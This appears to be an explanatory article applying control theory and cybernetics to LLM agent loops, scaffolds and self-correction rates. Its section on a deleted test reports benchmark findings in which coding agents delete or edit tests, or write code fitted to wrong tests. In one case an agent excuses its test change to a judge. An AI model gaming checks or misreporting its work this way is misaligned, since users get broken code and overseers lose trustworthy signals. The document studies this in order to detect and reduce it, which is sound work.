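# Control theory and cybernetics as models of LLM agent loops

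## Agent loops and the language of feedback control

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. By itself, it only produces text. An LLM agent combines this model with an ordinary program that acts on the text. The program runs a command the model has written, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. Engineers call this program the scaffold, or harness, and the repeated cycle the agent loop.

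Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how to make a system behave in a desired way, mostly by measuring what the system does and correcting it. Cybernetics, a related field from the 1940s, applies the same ideas to animals and societies as well as machines. Both fields study feedback loops, so their results may help predict whether an LLM agent that runs for hours will stay on its task, whether its mistakes will die out or pile up, and whether a person watching it can still correct it. How far those results apply depends a good deal on how literally one takes the comparison between an agent loop and a control loop.

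### One agent loop, step by step

Take a coding agent. A user has a small software project with forty automated tests, four of which fail, and asks the agent to repair it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine, handles requests of this kind. Applied to the four failing tests, the sequence would run roughly like this:

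1. The scaffold assembles the first input: standing instructions, a list of tools that the model may call, a note on permissions and the current folder, and the user's request.
2. The model returns a tool call, in this case a command that prints the faulty source file.
3. The scaffold runs the command and appends the call and its output to the input.
4. The model, now with the file's text in its input, proposes an edit. The scaffold writes the edit to disk.
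5. The model calls for a test run. The result comes back as "39 passed, 1 failed", with an error message.
6. A second edit follows, then a second test run, and all forty tests pass.
7. The model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call, and the loop stops.

In the last step of Bolin's account, the loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call. Test results affect when the loop ends only if the model's output depends on them.

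Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, compress all of this into two lines:

aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here cₜ is the context at step t, the whole sequence of tokens given to the model. The action aₜ is drawn at random from the policy π, which assigns each possible action a probability given that context, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. The observation oₜ is what the action returns, such as the file's text or the test report. The update rule f produces the next context from cₜ, aₜ and oₜ.

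In Codex, f is mostly concatenation. Each new input begins with the old one, unchanged, so the context grows with every step, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens per call. When the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the accumulated input with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far, a process Bolin calls compaction.

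The equations leave out the model's weights and the state of the project on disk. The weights, which are the numbers set by training, stay fixed during the loop while the context changes. The context records only part of the project's state, and that record is sometimes out of date. If a colleague changes a file between steps 4 and 5, the context does not reflect the change until a later command happens to reveal it.

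### Thermostats and coding agents

Control engineers have a name for each part of a feedback loop. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois use the example of a thermostat that holds a house at a desired temperature while doors open, the weather changes and people come and go. The house is the plant, the system under control. A thermometer is the sensor. The furnace is the actuator, which acts on the plant, and the controller turns the thermometer's reading into a command to the furnace. The desired temperature is the reference, r. Open doors and cold weather are disturbances, influences that the controller does not set. The error is e = r − y, where y is the measured temperature.

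The same names fit the coding agent, with some strain.

| Term | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | the house | the project's files and the machine they run on |
| Sensor | thermometer | test runs, file listings, error messages |
| Actuator | furnace | tools that write files and run commands |
| Reference | 20 °C | the user's request, or "no failing tests" |
| Disturbance | an open door | a colleague's edit, an updated software library |
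| Error | degrees below 20 | number of failing tests, if anyone counts them |
| Controller | the switching circuit | in dispute |

The last row is disputed because Wang and colleagues identify the model's policy as the regulator, whereas *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) identifies the scaffold as the regulator.

The error row leaves out a bigger difference in how the error is obtained. A thermostat subtracts one number from another, but a coding agent, as Wang and colleagues point out, receives a structured string of tokens such as a compiler error. There is no obvious way to subtract that string from a request in English. Counting failing tests gives a number, and the worked examples below use such numbers, but the count is a proxy for what the user wanted.

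Neither system sets its own reference, the goal it works toward. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) assumes throughout that outside considerations have already fixed the goal, and deals only with how to reach it despite disturbances. Ashby also points out that a loop that works from error can't respond to a disturbance in advance. A thermostat-controlled water bath gets no information that someone is about to put a cold flask into it, so it can respond only once the water has begun to cool. Similarly, a coding agent that learns of a bug from a failing test can correct it only after the bug is in the code. Feedforward control instead measures the disturbance itself before it has had its effect. "Feedback for physicists" (Bechhoefer, 2005) gives the example of a thermometer outside the building. An agent that reads a library's release notes before installing the update does something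 similar.

### Open and closed loops

In *Lecture 1* of a control course at Arizona State University, Peet defines an open-loop controller as one with actuation but no measurement. A heater on a timer is open-loop, and so is a language model that writes a whole program in one go while nobody runs the code. A closed loop adds a measurement that affects the next action.

Bechhoefer's formulas show how the measurement helps. Suppose it is 0 °C outside, the target is 20 °C, and each unit of heat raises the room temperature by G = 2 °C. An open-loop designer who knows G sets the heater to 10 units and gets 20 °C. Then someone leaves a window ajar and G falls to 1.6. The heater still delivers 10 units, and the room drops to 16 °C.

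Now close the loop. The controller sets the heat to u = K(r − y), with K = 50. The room settles where y = Gu, and a line of algebra gives

y = r · KG / (1 + KG)

The product KG is the loop gain, the size of the correction per unit of deviation after one trip round the loop. With the window shut, the loop gain is 100 and the room settles at 20 × 100/101 = 19.80 °C. With the window ajar, it is 80 and the room settles at 20 × 80/81 = 19.75 °C. Leaving the window ajar therefore lowers the temperature by about 0.05 °C, compared with 4 °C in the open loop. The closed loop never quite reaches 20 °C, but its designer doesn't need to know G accurately.

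There is a catch, and it matters for agents. Suppose the thermometer reads two degrees too high. The controller has no way to tell a false reading from a warm room, so the room settles at 18 × 100/101 = 17.82 °C, almost two degrees below the 19.80 °C that it reaches with a correct thermometer. Bechhoefer shows that this is a general trade: in a loop of this kind, the fraction of a disturbance that gets through and the fraction of a sensor error that gets through always add up to one. A loop that suppresses disturbances well will copy its sensor's mistakes faithfully. For the coding agent the sensor is the test suite. If one of the forty tests demands a wrong answer, an agent that responds strongly to test results will make the program give the wrong answer. (The exact sum holds for Bechhoefer's linear loop. For the agent it is only a reason to look at the tests.)

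A loop can also be closed in structure but behave like an open one. Wang and colleagues use the term "feedback blindness" for language models' tendency to repeat their previous plan without taking in the tool's result. For example, a test report is in the context, but the model takes the same next action as it would have without the report.

### Negative and positive feedback

Wang and colleagues define negative feedback as feedback that suppresses deviations from the reference, and positive feedback as feedback that amplifies them. An error message is "negative" in the everyday sense, but it produces negative feedback in this technical sense only if the edit that follows it shrinks the error.

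If a room is 4 degrees too cold and each round of correction removes half of the deviation, the deviations run 4, 2, 1, 0.5, and so on towards zero. Suppose two wires are then reversed, so that a cold room turns the heater down and each round adds half of the deviation instead. The deviations now run 4, 6, 9, 13.5. Only the sign of the correction has changed, but the deviation grows until something outside this calculation stops it, such as the heater reaching its lowest setting.

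A coding agent's errors can shrink or compound over successive rounds. If each edit fixes half of the remaining failures, four failing tests become two and then one. Errors can compound if the model misidentifies the cause of a bug and writes the mistaken explanation into the file as a comment. In the next round, the model reads the comment as part of an observation, where it looks like evidence, and bases later edits on it.

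Bechhoefer mentions switches and digital memory as uses of positive feedback. Negative feedback does not guarantee stability. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) describes a ship's steering engine that corrects too abruptly for the delay in its mechanism. The rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots further in the other direction, and the swings grow until the mechanism breaks down.

### From governors to language models

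Feedback devices existed long before any theory of them. Bechhoefer dates regulators of liquid level to more than 2,000 years ago and steam-engine governors to the eighteenth century; the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published an influential analysis of governors in 1868. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleague Julian Bigelow worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns at the future position of an aircraft, and came to think that feedback also governs voluntary movement. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when they reach for a pencil and then swing out of control. He said at once that this was a well-known condition called purpose tremor. In 1943 the three published a paper that, according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, "erased the difference between machines, animals, and, indeed, humans", and Wiener's 1948 book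 gave cybernetics its name. In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby rebuilt the subject on elementary algebra. His best-known result, the law of requisite variety, sets a minimum on the number of different responses a regulator needs. Meanwhile, control engineers developed the state-space description, which represents any system with a hidden state x, an input u and an output y, using one equation for how x changes and another for how y depends on x and u.

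That description is broad enough to cover a language model, and researchers began applying it to LLMs in 2023. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) treated LLMs as random dynamical systems that move in discrete steps and asked whether a suitable prompt can steer one to any state. They believed theirs was the first formal definition of controllability for such models. A few months later, *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defined the state as the entire token sequence, the input as the tokens an outsider inserts, and the output as the most recent tokens. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) also dates the acceleration of this work to 2023. It sorts the work into LLMs that help engineers design controllers, control ideas that help steer LLMs, and state-space analysis of the models' internals.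 Much of the early work concerned a single model and its prompt, but by 2026 Wang and colleagues were applying cybernetics to whole agents, including their tools, memory and scaffolds.

### Metaphor, fitted model, theorem

Somebody says of the coding agent, "the test-and-fix loop is stable". This could mean at least three things, and they need very different support.

The term may be a metaphor, borrowed from engineering to say that the agent tends to settle down. Ashby acknowledged that when two fields have similar structures, work in one can suggest ideas for the other but cannot prove anything about its laws. The statistician Cosma Shalizi is harsher. In *Cybernetics* (1996), a notebook entry that he has kept revising, he argues that the likenesses between control in animals, machines and societies are real but very general, at the level of "feedback" and the need for an information channel.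 In 2021 he added that this had been "a little harsh", since he had been too optimistic that people had absorbed those general ideas wherever they were useful. Feedback blindness in agents somewhat supports his later view, because it is useful to ask whether the test report affects the next edit, and asking takes no mathematics. Writing the loop as cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ) is by itself just as general, because almost any interactive program fits the equation for some f.

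An equation for an agent loop may be a model fitted to data. For example, if the number of failing tests, averaged over a few hundred runs, is 4, 2 and 1 after successive rounds, the data fit eₜ₊₁ = g·eₜ with g = 0.5, where eₜ is the average after round t. This equation predicts an average of 0.5 after the next round, and new runs can refute it. It holds only for conditions like those of the recorded runs. With a different LLM, a larger project or a recently compacted context, g may differ, or an equation of this form may not fit at all.

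A claim about an agent loop may also be a theorem. If eₜ₊₁ = g·eₜ holds at every round, with the same g between −1 and 1, then eₜ = gᵗ·e₀ and the error dies out. No experiment can overturn that implication, but only measurement can show whether the coding agent meets its condition. Soatto and colleagues make the same distinction about their own work. Anyone can check their arguments by deduction, but the conclusions apply to real models only as far as the assumptions do, and testing the assumptions takes experiments.

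The classical theorems also assume a kind of system that differs from an LLM, as Bhargava and colleagues point out. Tokens are discrete, whereas classical control deals mostly with continuous quantities. An LLM's state gets longer at every step instead of keeping a fixed size. Each new token comes from either the outside input or the model, whereas in an ordinary plant the input and the internal dynamics act at the same time. Bhargava and colleagues proved a bound for this setting on which outputs can be produced by controlling part of the input, but it covers only one self-attention head, a single component of the network. They studied whole models through experiments.

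Authors do not always say which of the three they are offering, but Du and Chan (2026) do in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of LLMs in physical control systems. In the systems they consider, the model acts as a slow supervisor that adjusts settings for a fast conventional controller. They treat the model's response time as delay, a failed call as a lost data packet, and hallucination (plausible but false output) as a bounded disturbance. From this they derive that if the fast loop tolerates disturbances to its input, and large errors by the model are improbable enough, the whole system stays within a region whose size depends on the model's error and the time between calls. They call this statement "a design template, not a theorem" and name the general lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

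The template requires a numerical measure of the model's error, which is the distance between the setting the model chose and the ideal one. That distance is a number of degrees for a temperature setting, but nobody has proposed a unit that control engineers would accept for the error of a coding agent that deletes the wrong folder.

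## Which part of an agent is the controller

The comparison between a thermostat and a coding agent left open which part of the agent is the controller. Researchers have answered this in at least four ways. Some call the language model the controller, and others the scaffold. A third group treats the model as the plant, which a person or a program steers from outside. In self-correction, a single model is both plant and controller. The label affects where an engineer looks for a fault, because engineers usually adjust the controller and take the plant as given.

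### The model as regulator

Wang and colleagues treat the model's policy as the regulator, the context as its state and the tool result as its feedback. For coding agents, they also identify the codebase as the plant, and the feedback is a list of ones and zeros recording whether each test passed. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way: "The model decides; the harness acts." On this view, the scaffold is closer to an actuator than to a controller.

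Wang and colleagues call their programme Agent Cybernetics. It pairs six laws of classical cybernetics with six design principles for agents.

| Classical law | Principle for agents |
|---|---|
| Feedback: correct in proportion to the error | Make every tool result count in the next decision |
| Requisite variety: a regulator needs at least as much variety as its environment | Give the agent enough distinct actions, and enough internal distinctions to choose between them |
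| Homeostasis: keep essential variables within a viable range, and let a slower loop revise the range | Restate the goal regularly, and revise it only after persistent failure |
| Black box: learn a system from its inputs and outputs | Probe before acting, and treat documentation as a hypothesis |
| Second-order cybernetics: a regulator can act on another regulator | Watch the agent's own reasoning for loops and misplaced confidence |
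| Channel capacity: corrections cannot arrive faster than the channel carries them | Keep in the context only what helps the next decision |

Two of these laws, requisite variety and channel capacity, rest on theorems that don't cover agents as they stand. Wang and colleagues require an agent's outputs and its internal states each to have at least as much variety as its environment. They don't prove this version or explain how to count any of the three varieties. Shannon's capacity theorem sets the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a noisy channel can carry information reliably. In the agent version, "capacity" means the part of the context that task-relevant content takes up, which changes whenever the scaffold adds or removes text. Shannon's capacity is a property of the channel and doesn't depend on the message, so his theorem doesn't apply to this other quantity.

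The remaining four laws are definitions or methods, and the principles that go with them are design advice, which needs testing but not proof. Wang and colleagues say that their recommendations are specific and falsifiable, and several are. They recommend that after a failed test the model must write a diagnosis, naming the failing test and the root cause, before the scaffold accepts another edit. Anyone could run the same tasks with and without this rule and count how often the agent repeats a failed plan. They also recommend putting the original specification back into the context every 20 to 50 steps, with a list of finished and unfinished items, and adding a simple statistical monitor that detects when the agent keeps repeating an action. They rate this kind of self-monitoring as the change that needs the fewest resources and adds the most value. Their position paper reports no trial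 of any of these recommendations.

All three changes are to the scaffold. Wang and colleagues call the model the regulator, but they make most of their repairs outside it.

### The scaffold as controller

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* concludes that the model by itself is open-loop, and that recovery from errors is a property of the scaffold. The agent's full state sₜ includes its context and any stored memory, but the model receives only c(sₜ), the part that the scaffold selects. Information from one call reaches the next only if the scaffold puts it back, and the model receives information about an error only if the scaffold passes it on. Among practitioners, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* similarly sorts the parts of a scaffold into guides, such as rules and reference documents, which act as feedforward, and sensors, such as static analysis and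 logs, which provide feedback.

The paper defines stability with a distance V(sₜ) = d(sₜ, Ω*), where Ω* is the set of states consistent with the goal. A run is stable if

E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] ≤ V(sₜ) for all t,

which means that the distance is not expected to grow at any step. Let the distance be the number of failing tests, and suppose three are failing. If the next edit removes one failure with probability 0.6 and adds one with probability 0.3, the expected number afterwards is 3 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 2.7, and the condition holds. Now put a weaker model into the same scaffold, one for which the two probabilities are the other way round. The expected number is 3.3 and the condition fails. The paper calls stability a property of the scaffold and not of the model, but its own definition averages over the model's possible actions, so stability depends on both.

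The paper defines control lag as τ = t_c − t_d, where t_d is the step at which the scaffold detects an anomaly (a tool failure, a malformed output, an empty result) and t_c is the step at which a corrective signal reaches the model. If a test runner crashes silently at step 5, the scaffold detects the crash at step 12, and the signal reaches the model at step 15, the control lag is 3 steps, even though the model worked from false information for 10. Because control lag excludes the time before detection, a scaffold that detects very little can still have a low control lag.

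As evidence the paper offers a grid of three models and three scaffolds. Each pair attempted the same 100 tasks twice, from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests for the repair. The minimal scaffold appended every earlier step to the context and never retried a failed tool. The improved one compressed the context, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failures. The full one added self-checks, anomaly detection and the ability to roll back. The percentages of tasks solved were:

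| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Switching scaffolds changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within one scaffold changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance across models. In six of nine comparisons, two models swapped rank when the scaffold changed.

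The ratio depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. They picked models within one point of each other on a public coding leaderboard and designed the scaffolds to differ widely, and they do not claim that the 7.8 ratio holds elsewhere. Three of the six swaps depend on gaps of half a point, which is one solved task in 200 attempts, and those pairs tied in the first of the two runs. Still, 13 points is a large difference, and public leaderboards show a similar one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the related SWE-bench Pro with one scaffold and 55.4% with another.

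The grid is a good reason to publish the scaffold along with the score, but it is weaker evidence that the scaffold is the controller. The researchers did not measure stability or control lag on the grid. They designed an experiment to test the control-theoretic reading by introducing small disturbances to the context and tool outputs and observing how well each scaffold damps them, but they have not run it. The logs support their case somewhat, since the full scaffold often flagged failed edits and useless test commands that the improved scaffold had let through. But the minimal scaffold, which the paper calls open-loop, also returned raw tool errors to the model. Those errors are measurements, so the loop is not open in Peet's sense. The models solved more than half of the tasks with the minimal scaffold.

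### The model as plant, and as its own controller

For someone who writes prompts, the model is the thing to be controlled, which control theory calls the plant. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) treats the model as a plant with hidden states and uses a controller to adjust its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it produces text. The paper compares prompting to open-loop control. How far a prompt can move a model is a question about reachable sets. The survey by Nosrati and colleagues covers work that treats the model as the controller as well as work that treats it as the plant.

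Whether a language model controls or is controlled depends partly on how engineers build the system. In *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Kara, Mate and colleagues built the managing side of a feedback loop in two ways and tested both on simulations of a sensor network and a malware outbreak. In one version, ordinary code monitored the system and carried out changes, while the model only analysed the readings and planned a response. In the other, the model had tools for reading and changing the state, and ran the whole loop as an agent. They found the first easier to control and explain, and the second more flexible but less predictable. They also mention earlier work that reverses the roles, in which a policy uses the user's cognitive state to revise the prompts of a model that writes explanations.

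Self-correction puts one model on both sides. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, call the model that generates an answer the plant, the request for a repair the control input, and an error detector the sensor. The detector gets its readings by questioning the same model. It samples five solutions and checks how far they agree, asks for a confidence rating on each step, and asks whether each step follows from the one before. A weighted sum gives a severity s between 0 and 1:

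s = 0.4 × (disagreement) + 0.35 × (lowest confidence, subtracted from 1) + 0.25 × (1 if any step fails the logic check)

In their example, a shop takes 20% off a price and then another 15% off the reduced price. The model adds the two discounts and answers 35%, but the right answer is 32%. Three of the five samples agree, confidence in the faulty step is 35 out of 100, and the logic check fails, so s = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 = 0.64. This is above the threshold of 0.3, so a correction follows.

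Suppose instead that the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. All five samples agree on 35%, the lowest confidence is 90, and the logic check passes. Then s = 0.035 and the loop does nothing. A failed furnace doesn't make a household thermometer less accurate, but here one misconception can make both the answer and the measurement wrong. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that self-correction of this kind breaks more answers than it fixes, though whether another round helps depends on rates that vary by model and task.

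### A deleted test

The four assignments look like this for the coding agent with forty tests.

| Controller | Plant | Control input | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model | the codebase | edits and commands | test results |
| the scaffold | the model and its context, roughly (the harness paper names no plant) | the next context | tool results and anomaly checks |
| the user, or a program that writes prompts | the model | the prompt | the model's output, if anyone checks it |
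| the model as critic | the same model as author | a request for repair | the model's own verdict |

Suppose that 39 tests pass and one fails, and the agent deletes the failing test. If the error signal is the number of failing tests, it falls from 1 to 0, as it would after a proper repair. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, quote a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file", and they built a benchmark to measure such behaviour. They altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, and told the agents to follow the specification. An agent can then pass only by cheating, either by changing the tests or by writing code that gives the wrong answer needed to pass them. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the realistic multi-file tasks in which one expected value was wrong.

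If the model is the controller, it chose a bad action on good information, and the fix is a better model or more training. Bobadilla and colleagues found evidence that the model matters when they ran two models in the same scaffold on 206 single-function tasks from the benchmark. Qwen3-235B cheated in 18 of 197 completed runs, 13 times by changing the tests. Mistral Large 3 cheated in 31 of 203, 28 times by fitting its code to the tests without changing them.

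If the scaffold is the controller, the fault is that it let the agent alter the tests, which are the scaffold's sensor, and then relied on the result. The repair is to make the test files read-only, or at least to detect that the number of tests has fallen from forty to thirty-nine. Measuring the control lag doesn't reveal this fault if the scaffold starts timing only after a tool failure, malformed output or empty result, because deleting a test causes none of these. Zhong and colleagues found read-only tests particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Read-only files don't prevent an agent from writing code that detects a test and returns the expected answer. Hiding the tests altogether reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents then did worse on the original tasks.

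If the model is the plant, the prompt was a poor control input, and the fix is to reword it. Zhong and colleagues tried four wordings on single-function tasks with contradictory tests. All four forbade changes to the tests. GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with the loosest prompt, which also told it to pass all the tests. The rate fell to 1% with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. On multi-file tasks, a stricter prompt lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%.

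If the model is both controller and plant, it approved its own work, and the fix is an independent judge. Zhong and colleagues gave transcripts of cheating to two other models, which caught 86–89% of the cheating on single-function tasks and 42–65% on multi-file ones. In one transcript, the agent defended its change as "backward compatibility" and the judge accepted the excuse. Zhong and colleagues did not compare these judges with an agent that judges itself, so their results don't show whether an independent judge does better.

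Repairs also cross the boundaries between the mappings. The scaffold that Bobadilla and colleagues built refuses to run a shell command until the model has declared what kind of action it is and why, and then compares the declaration with the files that actually changed. It exposed 44 of the 49 cheating runs, but in every one of those the model's stated reason gave the cheating away. The comparison with the changed files caught only three of them. A sensor in the scaffold was relying, for the most part, on the model's candour. (The same scaffold also flags any change to a protected test file, whatever the model declares, and that check needs no candour at all.)

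### Whether a mapping can be wrong

Each mapping can account for the agent's failure, and each could also have accounted for its success. If an analyst can choose the controller after seeing the result, the framework explains nothing, because no result can count against it.

I think this objection succeeds against a mapping that only assigns labels. The equations of the loop contain a policy π and an update rule f, and calling π the regulator or the plant changes neither. Two people who disagree only about the labels will therefore predict the same behaviour in every run.

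The usual reply is that each mapping predicts the effect of a different intervention, such as changing the model, the file permissions, the prompt or the judge. This helps, but it isn't enough to distinguish the mappings if each predicts only that its own repair will help. Zhong and colleagues found that prompts and permissions both reduced cheating, and that the rate of cheating differed between models. Those results would confirm all of the mappings. To be tested against the others, a mapping needs to predict which repair will help more, or where a repair will fail.

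*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* makes a testable claim, which fails if an experiment with long tasks and comparable models finds more variance across models than across scaffolds. This is a fair test of how much scaffolds matter, but it doesn't settle which part is the controller, because a new furnace may change a room's temperature more than a new thermostat does, and the furnace is still not the controller.

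The paper also claims that the response to an anomaly belongs to the scaffold and does not improve with a better model. One could test this by giving different models the same anomaly in the same scaffold and comparing what they do. Zhong and colleagues ran something close to this test when they let agents stop and flag a task for a human. With that option, GPT-5's cheating on multi-file tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and cheating by o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the same option but changed much less. If a contradictory test counts as an anomaly, the strong form of the claim is wrong, because the model largely determines whether the agent uses a response that the scaffold makes possible.

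The interventions also depend on each other. Making tests read-only helps when the model edits tests, and providing an exit helps when the model will use it. Whether the model or the scaffold is responsible may therefore have no general answer, though it can have one for a particular model, scaffold and failure.

That leaves a more practical use for the mappings, which is to separate what an engineer can change from what she must take as given. A company that rents a model through an interface can't retrain it, and may reasonably treat it as a plant. The laboratory that trained the model can change the policy itself. (An agent with permission to rewrite its own scaffold belongs in neither group, since it can change its own control law during a run.)

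The separation matters most for guarantees. In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) gave each feedback loop in a simulated dairy barn's ventilation system its own language-model operator. In one version, a fixed chain of rules settles every conflict between the loops' constraints, whatever the models propose. The models are clearly controllers there, but the guarantee about conflicts comes from the rules and would still hold if every model were replaced.

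## How loop gain decides whether another round of correction helps

Each time a language model produces an answer, the scaffold has to accept it or prompt the model to revise it. A revision may fix a wrong answer or break a right one. Engineers face a related choice when they decide how strongly a thermostat should respond to an error. They measure that strength as loop gain.

### Loop gain in a heated room

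In the heated room, the loop gain L = KG is the correction, in degrees, that one degree of deviation brings back. Suppose a draught would cool the room by d degrees if the heater did not respond, and let x be the cooling that remains once the heater has responded and the room has settled. The heater has made up Lx degrees, so x = d − Lx, which gives

x = d / (1 + L)

A draught that would cool a room by 5 °C without feedback cools it by 2.5 °C if the loop gain is 1, and by about 0.05 °C if it is 100. High gain suppresses disturbances because even a small remaining deviation produces a large correction.

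The formula assumes that the room does settle. Agents correct in separate rounds, as a heater does if its controller adjusts it once an hour. If each round removes a share k of the deviation while the disturbance adds d, then

x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t) + d

Here k is the loop gain per round. Take a deviation of 4 degrees with no further disturbance. With k = 0.5 it halves each round, and with k = 1 it vanishes in one round. With k = 1.5 each correction overshoots, but the deviation still dies out: 4, −2, 1, −0.5. With k = 2.5 it runs 4, −6, 9, −13.5 and keeps growing. Under a constant disturbance the deviation settles at d/k, so more gain still means a smaller deviation, but only while k stays below 2. (Delay between the measurement and the correction lowers that ceiling.)

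### Two rates and a limit

Self-correction has a gain of the same kind. Let Acc(t) be the share of answers that are right after t rounds of revision. The error correction rate (ECR) is the probability that a round turns a wrong answer into a right one. The error introduction rate (EIR) is the probability that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. If both stay the same from round to round,

Acc(t+1) = Acc(t)(1 − EIR) + (1 − Acc(t))·ECR

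The first term counts the right answers that survive the round, and the second counts the wrong answers that the round fixes. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation but calls 1 − EIR the "confidence level" and ECR the "critique score".

Accuracy stops changing when a round breaks as many answers as it fixes. Call that accuracy A*. Then A*·EIR = (1 − A*)·ECR, and so

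A* = ECR / (ECR + EIR)

Subtracting A* from both sides of the first equation gives

Acc(t+1) − A* = α·(Acc(t) − A*), where α = 1 − ECR − EIR

Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by α, so it removes a fraction ECR + EIR of that distance. This sum corresponds to the loop gain k.

The equation matches the heated room's exactly when it is written for the share of wrong answers, W = 1 − Acc. It becomes W(t+1) = (1 − ECR − EIR)·W(t) + EIR, so k = ECR + EIR and d = EIR. Unlike the draught, which does not depend on the heater, the disturbance here comes from the same revision that makes the corrections. Raising ECR increases the gain and raises the limiting accuracy. Raising EIR also increases the gain but lowers that limit, so the loop moves faster towards a worse accuracy.

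Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, a paper of 2026, turn the model into a rule: iterate only when

ECR/EIR > Acc/(1 − Acc)

Multiplying out the rule gives (1 − Acc)·ECR > Acc·EIR, which means the next round fixes more answers than it breaks. Solving for Acc gives Acc < ECR/(ECR + EIR), so the scaffold should continue only while accuracy is below its limit.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and has an ECR of 0.10. Whether it should revise depends on the EIR.

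| Answers out of 1,000 | EIR = 0.02 | EIR = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 900 | 900 |
| Broken in round 1 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Fixed in round 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Right after round 1 | 892 | 905.5 |
| Right after round 5 | 869 | 922 |
| Limit | 833 | 952 |

At this accuracy there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so ECR must be more than nine times EIR for revision to help. The break-even EIR is about 0.011. Suppose the first model, with its EIR of 0.02, gets a harder set of questions and starts with 600 right. If its rates stay the same, revision helps, because a round fixes 40 answers and breaks 12.

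Liu and Meng call their rule a stability threshold, which could mislead a control engineer. Both columns of the table describe stable loops. Their α values are 0.88 and 0.895, so deviations from the limit die out in both. The loops differ in whether the limit lies above or below the starting accuracy.

If ECR + EIR exceeds 1, α is negative and accuracy alternates around its limit. For example, with ECR = 0.9 and EIR = 0.6, the limit is 0.6, and accuracy that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.45, then 0.675, then 0.5625. A model that nearly always switches its answer to a yes/no question when challenged would behave this way. Yang and colleagues report that α lay between 0 and 1 in practice.

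The swings can't grow, however. Both rates are probabilities, so their sum is at most 2 and α is never below −1. At that extreme, every answer flips in every round, and accuracy alternates indefinitely between, for example, 0.9 and 0.1. The room's controller could diverge with a gain of 2.5, but this model can't because accuracy has to stay between 0 and 1. Accuracy can still sink towards zero without any instability, as it does with an EIR of 0.02 and an ECR of zero. The equation also tracks only whether answers are right or wrong, so it puts no limit on the cost of the revisions or the number of files an agent changes.

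### Rates measured on real models

Yang and colleagues tested the equation on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets. They estimated the two rates from one round of revision, used them to predict the accuracy curve, and let the models revise for five rounds. To prompt each revision, they asked the question again. The predicted and measured curves were close, but the team judged the fit from plots and ran only some of the 64 pairs of model and dataset.

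In a second, more direct test of the limit, the researchers gave Llama3-8B starting answers of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were right. After repeated revision, accuracy converged to the same value from every start, as the equation requires. A model can also start above this value, even though the researchers call it an upper bound. When they used the prompt "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, Llama3-8B's accuracy fell towards its limit.

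Liu and Meng tested newer models on GSM8K, on the harder problems of MATH, and on StrategyQA, which asks yes/no questions that require multi-step reasoning, to find the point at which revision begins to improve accuracy. (Their abstract gives the number of models as seven, though its own tally comes to eight.) Only three models did not lose accuracy. o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 was among those that got worse. The three models that did not lose accuracy all had an EIR below 0.5%, which Liu and Meng describe as a sharp boundary between helpful and harmful self-correction. An earlier version of the paper, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026), puts the EIR of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 0.2%.

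Under the paper's own rule, the EIR at which a model breaks even depends on its accuracy and its ECR, so the boundary is not fixed. With an ECR of 10%, a model breaks even at an EIR of 0.53% if it is right 95% of the time, and at 6.7% if it is right 60% of the time. The 0.5% boundary may therefore reflect how accurate the tested models already were.

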